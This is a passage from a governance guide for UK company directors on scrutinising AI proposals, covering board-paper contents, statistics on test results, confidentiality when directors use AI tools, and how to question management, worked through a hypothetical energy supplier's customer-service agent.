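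A director with four hours therefore has to spend more time on some papers than others. Giving the AI paper 45 minutes leaves 56 seconds a page for the rest, which is a small sacrifice if the AI paper contains the riskiest decision on the agenda.

Courts are unsympathetic to the argument that a board pack was too long. In March 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ruled on the companies regulator's case against former directors and officers of the casino group Star Entertainment. The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. According to *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), Justice Lee criticised this argument, relying on an earlier ruling that a board can and must control the information it receives.

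*AI and board reporting*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, says directors cope with long board packs by reading what looks central, scanning what seems material and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee thought that a long pack also has the unofficial purpose of protecting the people who prepared it from criticism.

The claim against Star's non-executives still failed. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* says this was because they were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to escalate material risks, but neither did so. The board packs contained some of the relevant facts, but these were in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports, and the non-executives had been given no reason to stop trusting management. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision*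 (2026) advises non-executives to ask for more information at any hint that what they have is poor.

The Australian ruling does not bind a UK court, but its reasoning is close to that in *Barings*. The ruling is less reassuring for a specialist director, who would notice at once if a table of test results gave no sample sizes.

### What an AI paper should contain

Any board paper should open with a summary, no longer than a page, of why the matter has come to the board now, what directors have to do, and the answers to the main questions. Pantelides also asks writers to set out the options and be candid about bad news. A board paper on AI needs further facts, because the system's behaviour can change without anyone proposing a change and a single percentage can hide most of the risk.

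| Item | What directors need | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decision sought | Whether to approve, advise or note, and what will happen if they do nothing | A paper "for noting" that describes a change already in the timetable |
| What the system may do unaided | Each action it can take before a person looks, with limits on money and volume | "Human in the loop", with no number of cases reviewed |
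| Test results | The number of cases, who chose them, what counted as an error, and results for the people most at risk | A percentage with no sample size |
| Incidents | Errors, near misses and complaints, including errors that staff caught | "No major incidents", with no definition of major |
| Changes since the last report | New model versions, users, data or permissions, and whether anyone repeated the tests | Tests that are older than the latest update |
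| Who checked the figures | A named person outside the project, and what that person examined | A project team that marked its own tests |
| Options rejected | Simpler software, more staff or no change, with costs and reasons | Only one option |
| Conditions for stopping | The measure, the level that triggers a stop, who gives the order, and how the work continues afterwards | "We will monitor this closely" |

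These items need not make the paper longer, since an author who has the facts can fit them on two pages. Pantelides suggests writing a paper so that the front stands alone for the board and the back can go separately to a committee. This suits AI well because the committee can work through the detailed test results. But any result the decision depends on belongs in the front, because directors with 13 minutes may never turn to the back.

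For significant decisions, the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) says a board paper could describe how management developed and challenged the proposal before bringing it to the board. Directors outside the project can then judge that process before turning to the result. This particularly helps non-specialists, who may not be able to assess a model but can see whether anyone outside the project team tried to find fault with it.

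Directors who ask for all eight items may find that nobody has done the work behind them. Only five of the 73 respondents to Dotto's survey said their board had a formal policy for an AI "kill switch". Nine said management supported its public claims about AI with an independent audit, 29 said it relied on internal validation only, and 35 said it provided no evidence. Claims in an annual report are usually prepared more carefully than those in an internal paper, so directors have little reason to assume that the figures in their board pack are better supported.

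### A paper on a customer-service agent

Take a hypothetical energy supplier that uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages about bills, meter readings and debts. The agent handles 500,000 cases a year, and at present a member of staff approves each reply before it goes out. In November the chief operating officer sends the board a 12-page paper marked "for noting". Its one-page summary makes four points:

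- The agent is 98 per cent accurate.
- It had no serious failures in 300 tests.
- The next phase will save £2.4 million a year.
- A human will remain in the loop.

A single sentence on page 9 explains that from January the agent will send its own replies and agree repayment plans with customers in debt, and that staff will see only the cases it refers to them. The board is therefore about to let an AI system make commitments to these customers, but the cover sheet asks directors to note progress. An appendix records that the supplier replaced the underlying model in September, so the 300 tests in July were run on the previous model.

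The accuracy figure is less reassuring once a director converts it into a number of errors. An error rate of 2 per cent on 500,000 cases a year is 10,000 errors, or about 27 a day. Some will be trivial, such as a wrong opening time for the call centre, but others could leave a customer with repayments they cannot afford. The summary does not separate the two.

The paper also omits the number of cases behind the 98 per cent. If someone marked 1,000 replies and found 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent, or roughly 6,000 to 15,000 errors a year. If someone marked 100 and found two wrong, the range is about 1,200 to 35,000 errors. (Both ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.) A board might accept the change on the larger sample but not on the smaller one.

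The paper also omits how many errors reach customers now. If staff catch half of the agent's mistakes when they approve its replies, customers receive 5,000 wrong answers a year, and removing the approval step would double that. But if staff approve almost everything unread, removing the step would make little difference to customers. The company would have been paying for a check that does not work, and directors should wonder whether its other "human in the loop" controls work.

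### What 300 clean tests can prove

The claim about serious failures is harder to judge, because finding none seems to settle the question. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be when a set of tests finds no failures.

If the agent fails seriously in one case in 100, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through any one test without a serious failure. Its chance of getting through 300 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about one in 20. An agent with a higher failure rate would be less likely to do so. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce the clean result less than 5 per cent of the time, which makes 1 per cent the upper limit here.

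The general formula comes from setting the chance of no failures in n tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p. When p is small, the answer is very close to 3 divided by n. For 500,000 cases a year, this gives the following limits.

| Tests with no serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Serious failures a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
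| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

The true number may be far below 5,000, and could even be zero, but the board cannot tell from the tests. This matters to the decision because if there were 5,000 serious failures a year and each cost £480 in compensation and staff time, they would cancel out the whole £2.4 million saving.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real cases and are independent of one another. If the team wrote 20 customer scenarios and reworded each one 15 times, it has closer to 20 independent tests than 300, and the upper limit rises to about 14 per cent. The limit is also higher for small groups of customers. If 2 per cent of cases involve people in serious debt, a random set of 300 tests would include about six of them. Six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent in that group, or 3,900 of its 10,000 cases a year. (The 39 per cent figure uses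 the full formula because the shortcut is too rough for so few tests.)

The company doesn't need to pay for 30,000 new tests, because it already has better evidence than the paper contains. Staff have been approving or correcting the agent's replies on nearly 1,400 live cases a day, so about three weeks of records since the September update would cover 30,000 real cases on the current model. Someone independent would have to recheck a sample, because staff in a hurry miss errors. Even so, the most useful page management could add to this paper is a table of what staff corrected and how serious each error was.

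### From the first reading to the meeting

All of this takes time that directors may not have. Pantelides recommends sending papers at least five working days before the meeting, but in only 48 per cent of organisations do directors always get that long, and in 17 per cent they rarely or never do. The Department for Education's *Producing effective board reports for strong governance* sets a similar minimum of one week for those who govern schools. With five working days, a non-executive can work through these steps:

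1. Read for the decision. Before anything else, find out what will be different after the meeting, or after the next date in the project plan, and who will have agreed to it. In the energy supplier's paper that means finding page 9.
2. Mark the gaps. Go through the paper against the eight items and separate the gaps that could change the decision from those that are merely interesting.
3. Send written questions, ideally three working days before the meeting. They should go to the executive who sponsors the paper, through the company secretary and with a copy to the chair, and the answers should go to every director.
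4. Speak to the author if the written answers are unclear or if the problem is easier to explain than to write down.
5. Ask the chair for more time or a better paper, before the meeting and not during it.

Five questions would be enough for the energy supplier:

- What must the board approve, and what will happen in January if it does not?
- How many of the agent's replies have staff corrected since the September update, and how many of the errors were serious?
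- Who chose the 300 test cases, who marked them, and how many involved customers in debt?
- What else did management consider, such as letting the agent answer questions about meter readings while staff keep approving repayment plans?
- What result would make the company bring back staff approval, who would order it, and are there enough staff to do it?

Sending questions in advance gives management time to gather evidence, such as three weeks of correction records. If the director first asks for those records in the meeting, management will probably promise to send the figures later, and the agent may be live before they arrive. Advance notice also lets management prepare a polished answer, so questions that test how well an executive understands the system can wait for the meeting.

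Talking to the paper's author can be the most productive quarter of an hour in preparing for the meeting. People who write AI papers are often technical staff who have never attended a board meeting, and only 56 per cent of organisations give management a clear, detailed brief. According to Pantelides, 49 per cent of directors rate their packs good or excellent where writers get such a brief, compared with 14 per cent where they do not. Organisations that brief writers well probably do other things well too, so the brief may not explain the whole difference. But the gap still suggests that papers are often bad because nobody told the author what the board needed. Management may also have left out or softened bad news, which is harder to deal with and needs questioning in the meeting.

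The director should arrange the call with the paper's author through the sponsoring executive, who may want to join. If the author reveals something important, such as a batch of wrong repayment plans in October, the director should ask for it to go to the whole board in writing, so that the other non-executives also know about it before the meeting.

The FRC's guidance gives a director good grounds for approaching the chair. It makes the chair responsible for a timely flow of accurate, high-quality and clear information and for allowing enough time for debate, and it lists poor papers and insufficient notice among the risk factors for bad decisions. The guidance is not mandatory, but a chair would find it awkward to dispute. It also suggests inviting executives to explain an issue well before the board decides, which in this case would have meant a discussion in the summer, before the company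 had committed to a January launch date.

A request is more likely to succeed if it comes with a proposal. The chair could ask for a one-page supplement, allow more time for the item, call an extra meeting or commission an independent review. The board could also let the agent send replies about meter readings in January and decide on debt cases once the evidence comes in. The director should acknowledge that postponing the whole change by a month would cost the company about £200,000 in lost savings. A supplement based on records the company already holds might take a few days.

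### Where preparation becomes management

A non-executive may ask what evidence supports a proposal, tell management that it is not enough, and refuse to support the proposal until the evidence improves. Management decides how to produce the evidence and what to do about the result. Whether a request stays within the non-executive's role often depends on how the director phrases it.

| Oversight | Management |
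|---|---|
| Asking how often the agent fails with customers in debt | Writing the test cases |
| Asking why the company chose this supplier and what it rejected | Telling the team which model to buy |
| Asking who can switch the agent off, and whether anyone has practised it | Telling the technical team to switch it off |
| Telling the sponsor that the paper hides the decision on page 9 | Redrafting the paper |

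Redrafting is the most tempting of these for a specialist director, who may see what is wrong with the tests and be able to fix them in an afternoon. It is better to explain the weakness to the sponsor and let the team fix it. Redrafting would improve the paper, but the specialist would then be judging their own work in the meeting, while the other directors would take the figures for management's own view and rely on the specialist to challenge them. If the team keeps needing such help, the company should hire an adviser.

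Setting a standard is less clear-cut. Suppose the specialist asks for evidence that the rate of serious failures is below one in 1,000. The board decides how much risk to accept, so the request is legitimate if it reflects what the board has agreed. If the board has never discussed the figure, a team may treat one director's number as an instruction and spend a month trying to meet it. The director should ask the chair to put the acceptable rate on the agenda, or ask management to propose one.

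A single call about a paper is preparation, but weekly calls with the head of AI start to look like a reporting line, which could raise the standard that section 174 sets for the director.

### Using AI to read the pack

A director who is short of time can use an AI tool to summarise a 220-page pack in a minute or two, search it, and compare it with earlier packs. If 100 of the pages are routine reports, reading them at 65 seconds a page would take about 110 minutes. Reading a summary and checking the parts that look odd might take 20 minutes, which leaves almost an hour and a half more for the important papers.

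A summary tends to reproduce the author's emphasis. A fair summary of the energy supplier's paper might correctly report that the agent is 98 per cent accurate, had no serious failures in 300 tests and will save £2.4 million, and that the board should note progress. It could easily omit the sentence on page 9 and the September update, because the author treated both as minor. With a good model, such omissions are probably a bigger danger than invented facts, and they are harder to spot.

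Andrew Likierman of London Business School raises two further concerns in Board Intelligence's *Section 172 in the age of AI*. If every director reads the same AI summary, they may all arrive with the same first impression, which weakens the main reason for having several directors. A director who has skimmed summaries of ten items may also feel well informed without knowing any of them well enough to challenge management. Section 173 of the Companies Act requires each director to exercise independent judgement, which someone who had read only a summary would find difficult to demonstrate.

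The summary may also have been written by AI. Pantelides recommends using AI to draft the executive summaries of long reports, and suggests that directors can use it to summarise papers that lack a good one. If both happen, the director may be reading an AI summary of an AI summary. Sharry and colleagues advise management to disclose whether and how it used AI to prepare the papers, and directors to disclose how they used it to digest them. Pantelides adds that the executive who presents a paper is accountable for its content, however it was drafted.

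It is better for a director to read the important papers first and then ask the tool to look for problems. One governance professional told Pantelides that AI is "quite good at identifying the gaps" when asked what is missing. The Chancellor of the High Court, a senior judge, described a similar use in a speech, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). After writing a judgment, he asks a secure version of Microsoft Copilot to find internal inconsistencies. He finds it "remarkably effective", though he does not always agree with it. A director who asked for every date in the energy supplier's paper would see at once that the tests came before the update. Comparing the paper with last year's might show that management has changed its definition of a serious failure.

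Which AI tool a director uses matters more than what they ask it, because board papers contain confidential information and sometimes legal advice. Legal professional privilege lets a company withhold legal advice from its opponents in litigation, but only if the advice stays confidential. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal considered the conduct of immigration lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. One of them had also uploaded official decision letters to ChatGPT to summarise them for clients. The tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege. It said closed tools such as Copilot could summarise documents without those risks. As the Law Gazette pointed out, the tribunal used "open-source" to mean open to the public, not software whose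 code anyone may inspect.

This was the first time an English court or tribunal had addressed the point directly, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. But the remarks were incidental to a case about lawyers' conduct, and they do not bind the High Court. They may also be too sweeping, since text typed into a chatbot does not automatically appear on the internet. The Chancellor accepted that there might be more to say about the facts, but he thought nobody could assume that a public system keeps information confidential. He saw little risk to privilege when a lawyer uses a secure system. A director has no reason to risk privilege by putting the company's legal advice into a public chatbot.

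UK guidance takes a similar position. In November 2026 the Chartered Governance Institute published recommendations on managing information in digital and AI-enabled boardrooms. Drawing on them, Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) advises companies to keep board papers out of personal AI tools and to permit only the tools, features and uses that they have approved. The risk to privilege covers the uploaded document, the director's prompts and the answers. Sharry and colleagues warn that AI chats, like emails, may have to be produced in litigation. A director's question such as "is the COO hiding something on page 9?" could therefore be read out in court. AI transcripts of the meeting raise similar problems, which are better discussed with the minutes.

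Practice is well behind the guidance. Only 5 per cent of the governance professionals and directors in Pantelides's research were confident that their organisation used AI smartly in board reporting, and unacknowledged use was already widespread. Pantelides argues that general-purpose AI tools are not always suited to board work. That may be right, but Board Intelligence sells specialised tools, and the confidentiality argument applies to any tool the company has not checked.

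Non-executives are especially likely to use the wrong tool because they work part-time, often on their own devices, and may not have access to the company's systems. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards* identifies this lack of access as one of the barriers to proper use in Australia, where individual directors' "shadow" use has outpaced board policy. A ban on personal tools will not change much if the company offers nothing in their place. The company secretary can provide an approved tool inside the portal where directors already receive their papers, and make sure it can search earlier packs. A director on three boards will then have three tools, and must keep each company's papers in that company's tool.

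## Questioning management about AI

Questions that test how well executives understand an AI system are the ones to keep for the meeting. They help only if directors can judge the answers, and research on how boards question technical executives suggests that many directors cannot do this and do not realise that they cannot.

### A study of boards and cyber security

The research concerns cyber security, which reached board agendas before AI did. *Inexpert Supervision* (Lowry, Vance and Vance, 2026) draws on 41 interviews with 38 people: 20 directors, 11 executives in charge of cyber security and seven consultants who advise boards on it. Five of the directors counted as experts because they had managed cyber security themselves.

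The researchers wanted to know whether expertise changes the kind of oversight directors provide. In agency theory, the board is an independent check on managers, who may put their own interests first. Institutional theory predicts that directors who are unsure what works will copy what regulators, professional bodies and other boards regard as proper. The result can be symbolic oversight, which follows accepted practices but does not test what management says. For example, a board can receive a security report every quarter and ask questions about it without learning whether the company is secure.

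The table shows whether interviewees thought cyber expertise substantially affects how directors question a CISO. It covers 13 of the 15 non-expert directors and 13 of the 18 executives and consultants.

| Group | Yes | No | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert directors | 5 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-expert directors | 3 (23%) | 8 (62%) | 2 (15%) |
| Executives and consultants | 12 (92%) | 0 | 1 (8%) |

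Experts have an obvious interest in thinking that expertise matters. The executives and consultants are more persuasive because many of them have answered questions from both expert and non-expert directors, although some may hope to join boards themselves.

Most of the expert interviewees said boards without cybersecurity expertise often ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or reactive ones, such as "Could that happen to us?" after an attack on another company. The first lets the executive choose what to talk about. The second is reasonable, but several CISOs said such questions came after prominent breaches, and some interviewees said interest faded with the news coverage. With other questions, directors were asking to be taught about the subject. Directors can ask similar questions about AI, such as "Are we using AI responsibly?"

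The non-experts took their oversight role seriously. One said that directors are not afraid to admit what they don't know and that they "ask the right questions". Eight of the 15 thought effective oversight did not require cyber expertise, and some argued that broad business judgement was worth more. They have a point, since a director needs no technical knowledge to ask what happens to a customer who gets a wrong answer. But their confidence came partly from following accepted practices, which do not show a director whether management's answer was any good. Lowry and colleagues conclude that pressing these directors to try harder would change little, because they already believe they are doing the job properly. The threat of legal liability would change little for the same reason.

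### Executives who coach the board

Most interviewees saw educating the board as part of a CISO's job when directors knew little about security. Some CISOs also told directors what a good security programme looked like and how mature the company's own should be. One steered the board towards a particular kind of audit, and another gave it a list of questions to ask. The researchers call this circular governance, because the executives the board oversees set the terms of the oversight.

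Directors unavoidably need some coaching from management, because if a company has built an AI agent, the people who built it are best placed to explain how it works. This becomes a problem when those people also define success. A board can let the head of AI explain the system but take the standard for judging it from elsewhere, such as internal audit, another company that uses the same product, or the board's own statement of how much risk it will accept.

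Two directors in the study tried to do more than the formal process required, with different results. One, a non-expert, held regular "deep dive" meetings with the company's technology and security chiefs. The technology chief described these as three to four hours of training for the director. At another company, an expert director suggested an independent review of cyber security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the expert replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The company's security chief later said that without this push the company would not have had the review and might never have adopted its current way of measuring progress.

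Any director could have asked for that review, but expertise probably helped this one to ask without a specific suspicion and to judge whether the reviewers had looked in the right places. A non-specialist who wants an outside review of an AI system should therefore also ask someone outside the project team to help set the review's scope.

### Bad news that does not reach the board

Although coaching can be well meant, filtering, which means leaving out or softening bad news in reports to the board, usually serves somebody's interests. One CISO described filtering by two successive bosses, both chief information officers. The first gave a standing instruction to "paint your performance in the best possible light", and the second refused to show the board figures that made the company's security spending look inefficient.

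Four of the five expert directors and 12 of 16 executives and consultants saw filtering as a concern, but only four or five of the non-expert directors did (the paper's counts and percentages don't match). Some non-experts compared CISOs to internal auditors, who have no reason to hide things. One asked why a CISO would conceal a bad finding that could help them win a bigger budget.

To check the experts' view, the researchers surveyed another 33 CISOs. They asked what percentage of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better. The median answer was 40 per cent, and only one respondent said zero. Asking about other people is a standard way to get franker answers about behaviour few would admit to. The answers suggest that people in the job regard filtering as ordinary, but they do not establish that 40 per cent of CISOs filter, because the survey measured impressions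 and only 2 per cent of those invited replied.

The argument about budgets is fair for a CISO, who may even exaggerate a threat to get more money, but it is weaker for an AI project. The project's executive sponsor has usually promised savings by a certain date, so directors should expect the sponsor to be optimistic.

Directors can also find it hard to tell whether management is filtering information or communicating it poorly. One expert director said that security briefings were either too abstract for the board to examine or too technical for it to understand, and could not say whether this was deliberate. Whether or not it is, directors can ask for the missing fact and ask to hear it from the person who ran the tests.

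### How far the findings apply to AI in the UK

The researchers found their interviewees through snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others. This is often the only way to reach directors, but people tend to suggest those they know, who may think as they do. If one of the five expert directors had been a sceptic, the result would have been 80 per cent instead of 100. The study records what interviewees thought about questioning, but it did not measure whether better questions led to better decisions or fewer breaches.

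American regulators and professional bodies shaped these boards' practices. The CISOs in the study were not powerful, and the researchers concluded that directors deferred to them because of a gap in knowledge. The problem could be worse in the UK, where the sponsor of an AI project may be the chief operating officer, who sits on the unitary board as an equal. A non-executive who questions the project may then face both a gap in knowledge and a senior colleague with a stake in the answer.

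APRA, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds in Australia, examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that many boards were still developing the technical literacy they needed to challenge management effectively (APRA, 2026). They also relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without enough scrutiny of risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. Vendors have even more reason than executives to reassure the board.

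Boards are unlikely to fix their lack of AI expertise quickly through recruitment. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, directors named AI as their boards' leading capability challenge. Yet 81 per cent rated fit with the board's culture as very important in their next recruit, against 27 per cent for specialised expertise in areas such as cyber and AI.

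### Why the follow-up matters more than the first question

A consultant told Lowry and colleagues that anyone can find the first question in a downloadable beginner's guide. The valuable questions are the second to the fifth, which depend on what the CISO has just said. Executives can prepare for an opening question and answer it with favourable facts. To ask a good follow-up, a director has to notice what the answer left out.

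Take an energy supplier whose AI agent is due to start answering customers without staff approval in January. A director asks how many serious errors staff have caught since the vendor updated the model in September. The chief operating officer says 40 in 80,000 replies, or one in 2,000, which sounds safe. Another director asks how many of the 40 involved customers in debt, and the answer is 30. Only about 1,600 of the replies went to these customers, so their error rate is about one in 53. The first answer was true, but a board that stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

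The second question took no knowledge of AI, only the habit of asking whom an average might hide. Non-specialists can learn several follow-ups of this kind:

- "Which customers does that leave out?" splits an average into the groups that matter.
- "When did that last happen?" shows whether anyone has used a procedure that exists on paper.
- "Who disagreed?" brings out objections that the project team has already heard.
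- "How do you know?" separates what someone measured from what the supplier claimed.

These will not cover everything. If the chief operating officer says that accuracy rose to 99 per cent on a standard test, a specialist would ask whether the model had already seen the questions in training. Few other directors would think to ask this, and some would not know how to interpret the answer. One expert in the study described briefings where the directors nod and thank the CISO although nothing has been communicated. If that happens, the most useful follow-up may be to ask the executive to explain the answer again in terms of customers or money.

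### What question lists are good for

Directors who are unsure what to ask can find many lists of questions. An expert director told Lowry and colleagues that non-experts tend to rely on questions from professional bodies without fully understanding them. This is one person's observation, but it is consistent with what others said about directors who could ask a question but not interpret the answer.

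The best-known British list of questions is in *AI Governance in the Boardroom* (2025), from the Institute of Directors (IoD), a membership body for company directors. It sets out 12 principles and more than 90 questions for boards to consider, which would allow about 13 seconds per question in a 20-minute agenda item. Most can be answered yes or no, and an executive could often truthfully say yes about a system that is not under control.

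| What the IoD suggests boards ask | How a truthful "yes" can mislead | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a clear process for pausing a system that causes harm | Nobody has ever used the process | "When did someone last switch it off, and how long did it take?" |
| Whether a human is in the loop for high-stakes decisions | Staff approve almost everything unread | "How many replies did staff change last week?" |
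| Whether there are thresholds for a system that drifts or degrades | The threshold is too high to be reached | "What was the last alert, and what did you do about it?" |
| Whether contracts with suppliers include safety requirements | They do not cover changes to the model | "What can the supplier change without telling us?" |

The IoD calls these "reflective checklists" and does not offer them as a script for a meeting. It treats "we're not sure" as a useful answer because it shows a board where to start. Used this way, a list can help a board find subjects that nobody has raised. The company secretary could go through the 12 principles once a year, mark those the board has not discussed, and add them to the agenda. Management could answer the yes-or-no questions in writing, so that the board could spend the meeting on the answers that look doubtful. A list can also help a director who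 is reluctant to look ignorant, since it is easier to ask a question that a respected body recommends.

AI tools now produce questions too. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards are using them to rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. An approved tool that has been given the board paper can suggest questions specific to it, so it is more useful than a general list. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) argues that as AI expands what boards can question, people may expect more diligence from directors. Jørgensen has the same commercial interest as Pantelides, a colleague at Board Intelligence, but the prediction is plausible.

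Reading out a question written by an AI tool does not make a director any better at judging the reply. The tool is probably more useful for rehearsal. The director can ask it to answer as a defensive chief operating officer would, and practise asking follow-up questions.

### A question sequence for the customer-service agent

At the energy supplier's meeting, the board could cover most of what matters with four opening questions. Each table below gives a good answer and an evasive one to one of these questions, with three follow-ups to each answer. Whichever answers management gives, the board would ask 16 questions. At a minute and a half each, these would take 24 minutes, so the chair should allow half an hour and divide the opening questions among several directors.

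The first opening concerns the evidence: "What have staff had to correct since the September update?"

| | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Management's reply | "They corrected 1,600 of 80,000 replies, and 40 of the errors were serious. Internal audit rechecked 500 replies that staff had approved and found five more errors." | "Performance has been very strong, and customers love it." |
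| Next question | "How many of the 40 involved customers in debt?" | "How many replies did staff correct last week?" |
| Then | "Were any of the five that staff missed serious?" | "If nobody has counted, how do we know the agent can manage without them?" |
| Then | "Are serious errors becoming rarer, or have they stayed level since September?" | "Can we have a count, with the serious errors listed, before we decide?" |

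The good answer gives directors the figures they need to work out how many mistakes reach customers, though they might not like the results. Five errors in 500 approved replies is 1 per cent, which suggests that nearly 800 wrong answers have reached customers since September and that staff catch about two-thirds of the agent's mistakes.

Directors can next ask who can stop the system, and a concrete case works better than a general question: "Suppose it's 2am on a Sunday and the agent is offering people repayments they can't afford. Who switches it off?"

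| | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Management's reply | "The duty manager, without asking anyone. We practised in October, and it took 25 minutes." | "We have robust escalation procedures, and the supplier monitors the service around the clock." |
| Next question | "How would the duty manager find out that something was wrong?" | "Whose job is it tonight?" |
| Then | "What happens to the plans the agent has already agreed?" | "Could that person do it without the supplier?" |
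| Then | "Who would answer customers on Monday, and will we still employ them in the summer?" | "When did anyone last try?" |

If nobody notices the fault until nine on Monday morning, the agent will have handled about 1,770 more cases, about 35 of them from customers in debt. The question about Monday's staff is easy to forget. If the promised savings come from cutting the team that now approves replies, the company may be unable to manage without the agent a few months after launch, and nobody would dare to switch it off even though the switch still worked.

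APRA expects boards to oversee clearly defined triggers for action when AI does not work as expected. Directors can find out whether management has such triggers by asking, "What result would persuade you to postpone the launch?"

| | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Management's reply | "More than one serious error in every 1,000 debt cases. We are well short of that standard, so we would keep staff approval for repayment plans." | "No system is perfect, and we will keep everything under review." |
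| Next question | "Did you choose that figure before or after you saw the results?" | "What would a bad first month look like?" |
| Then | "How many cases will you need to check before you can say you have met it?" | "Has a test result ever made the team delay or drop anything?" |
| Then | "Does anyone's bonus depend on launching in January?" | "Who in the company is most worried about this, and can we hear from them?" |

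In reply to the second follow-up to the good answer, an honest sponsor would have to tell the board that repayment plans cannot go live in January. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 debt cases in a row without a serious error. It handles about 27 a day, so this would take almost four months even if the agent made no serious errors.

The last opening question is "What have we asked the supplier that it would not tell us?" Many companies will struggle to answer it. The FCA spoke to about 140 financial firms during 2025 and reported that they found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks (MLex, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026). In October it warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

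| | Good answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Management's reply | "It won't say what data it trained the model on, or show us its own tests of the September update. It has agreed to give us ten days' notice of the next one." | "They are a world leader with every certificate you could want, and we have a very close relationship." |
| Next question | "What do we test ourselves because of that?" | "Do those certificates cover the quality of the answers, or only security?" |
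| Then | "Can we stay on the old version until we have finished?" | "How did we find out about the September update?" |
| Then | "What can we do if it changes the model without notice?" | "Does the contract let us audit them, and must they tell us about incidents?" |

The sponsor may not know the answer to the last question on the evasive side, which is probably no. APRA found little evidence that firms' contracts dealt specifically with audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how suppliers handle data. Few firms had tested a way to replace a critical AI provider. Suppliers normally keep some information secret, and a small customer cannot make a large developer publish its training data. The board can still accept the product if the company tests what the supplier will not explain and can limit the damage when a test fails.

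A sponsor who answers evasively may be hiding something, but may also be nervous or never have been asked the question before. Directors therefore follow up with narrower questions that are easier to answer, which lets an executive who knows the facts state them. If three narrow questions produce no answer, management either does not know or will not say, and the board should not approve the launch.

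### Asking so that colleagues can join in

A specialist could ask all 16 questions, probably better than anyone else, but the other directors might then stop preparing for AI items and defer to the specialist. Technical language makes this more likely. "Was the evaluation set held out?" is a good question, but most of the board won't understand it or the answer. "Had the model already seen the test questions?" means almost the same thing, and every director can judge the answer.

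It also helps to explain the reason for a question, for instance that a model can score well on questions it has memorised. After the reply, the specialist can restate it in plain words: "So about one reply in 50 to customers in debt is seriously wrong. Have I understood that?" The executive can then correct the statement, and another director can follow up. A former retailer may know how customers in debt behave, while an accountant will want to know whether the savings account for compensation.

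One non-expert in Lowry and colleagues' study, whose board included an expert, had noticed no difference between the expert's questions and anyone else's. The researchers classify this as the view that expertise does not affect questioning. It could also mean that the expert asked in language everyone understood, or that her colleagues could not recognise a better question.

Expertise can also help a director to hold back, as the study noted. A CISO warned the researchers that experts may get too involved and take up the security team's time. A specialist should usually leave a question unasked in the meeting if:

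- no possible answer would change the board's decision or its conditions;
- it concerns how the team should build the system, which is management's choice;
- another director is already getting somewhere with a simpler question;
- the answer is a table of figures, which management could send in writing;
- it would force a junior presenter to contradict their boss in front of the board.

In the last case the specialist can put the question to the boss instead, or ask the chair to have internal audit look into it. A specialist who is holding back should still raise a serious flaw that nobody else has seen. For example, if the discussion is ending and nobody has noticed that the September update made the July tests irrelevant, the specialist has to point this out, however many questions they have already asked.

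### Signs that questioning has failed

Directors often leave a meeting reassured after questioning that achieved nothing. In the cyber study, one non-expert director felt "pretty good" about the board's diligence, while an expert described briefings that drew one or two perfunctory questions before the board moved on. A board therefore needs signs that do not depend on how directors feel:

- The answers would have been equally true of any other company or system.
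- Nobody asked a second question about the same point.
- Only the specialist spoke, or everyone waited to see whether the specialist was satisfied.
- The questions followed the week's news and ignored the system on the agenda.
- Every measure of success came from the project team or the supplier.
- Management promised to "come back on that", and the board approved the proposal anyway.

Any of these can happen once in a good meeting, but a pattern over several meetings is harder to excuse. If a year of questions about AI has never led management to change a date, a limit or a figure, or to withdraw a paper, the board's questions were probably easy to answer, although management's proposals may have been excellent.

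The chair can check that directors understand the proposal before the board decides. At the energy supplier, the chair could ask a director with no technical background to explain why the agent is safe enough to deal with customers in debt, and what would make the company stop it. If the director can only repeat that the agent is 98 per cent accurate, the board needs to ask more questions or put off the decision.

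## What minutes and action items can and cannot secure

The minutes are usually the only lasting record of what the board decided and why. Tasks from the discussion go into an action log, each with an owner and a due date. A board needs both records to hold management to what it agreed, but an AI system can keep making the same mistakes while the minutes and the log look in order.

### What the law requires

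Under section 248 of the *Companies Act 2006*, every company must record minutes of all proceedings at its directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years. If it does not, every officer in default commits an offence and faces a fine of up to £1,000. Directors count as officers, as does the company secretary, so a non-executive can be liable.

The Act specifies little about what minutes must contain. Once the chair has signed them, section 249 makes them evidence of what happened at the meeting unless someone proves otherwise. A bare list of decisions might satisfy section 248, but it would not help a director who later has to show reasonable care, skill and diligence under section 174.

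### What good minutes record

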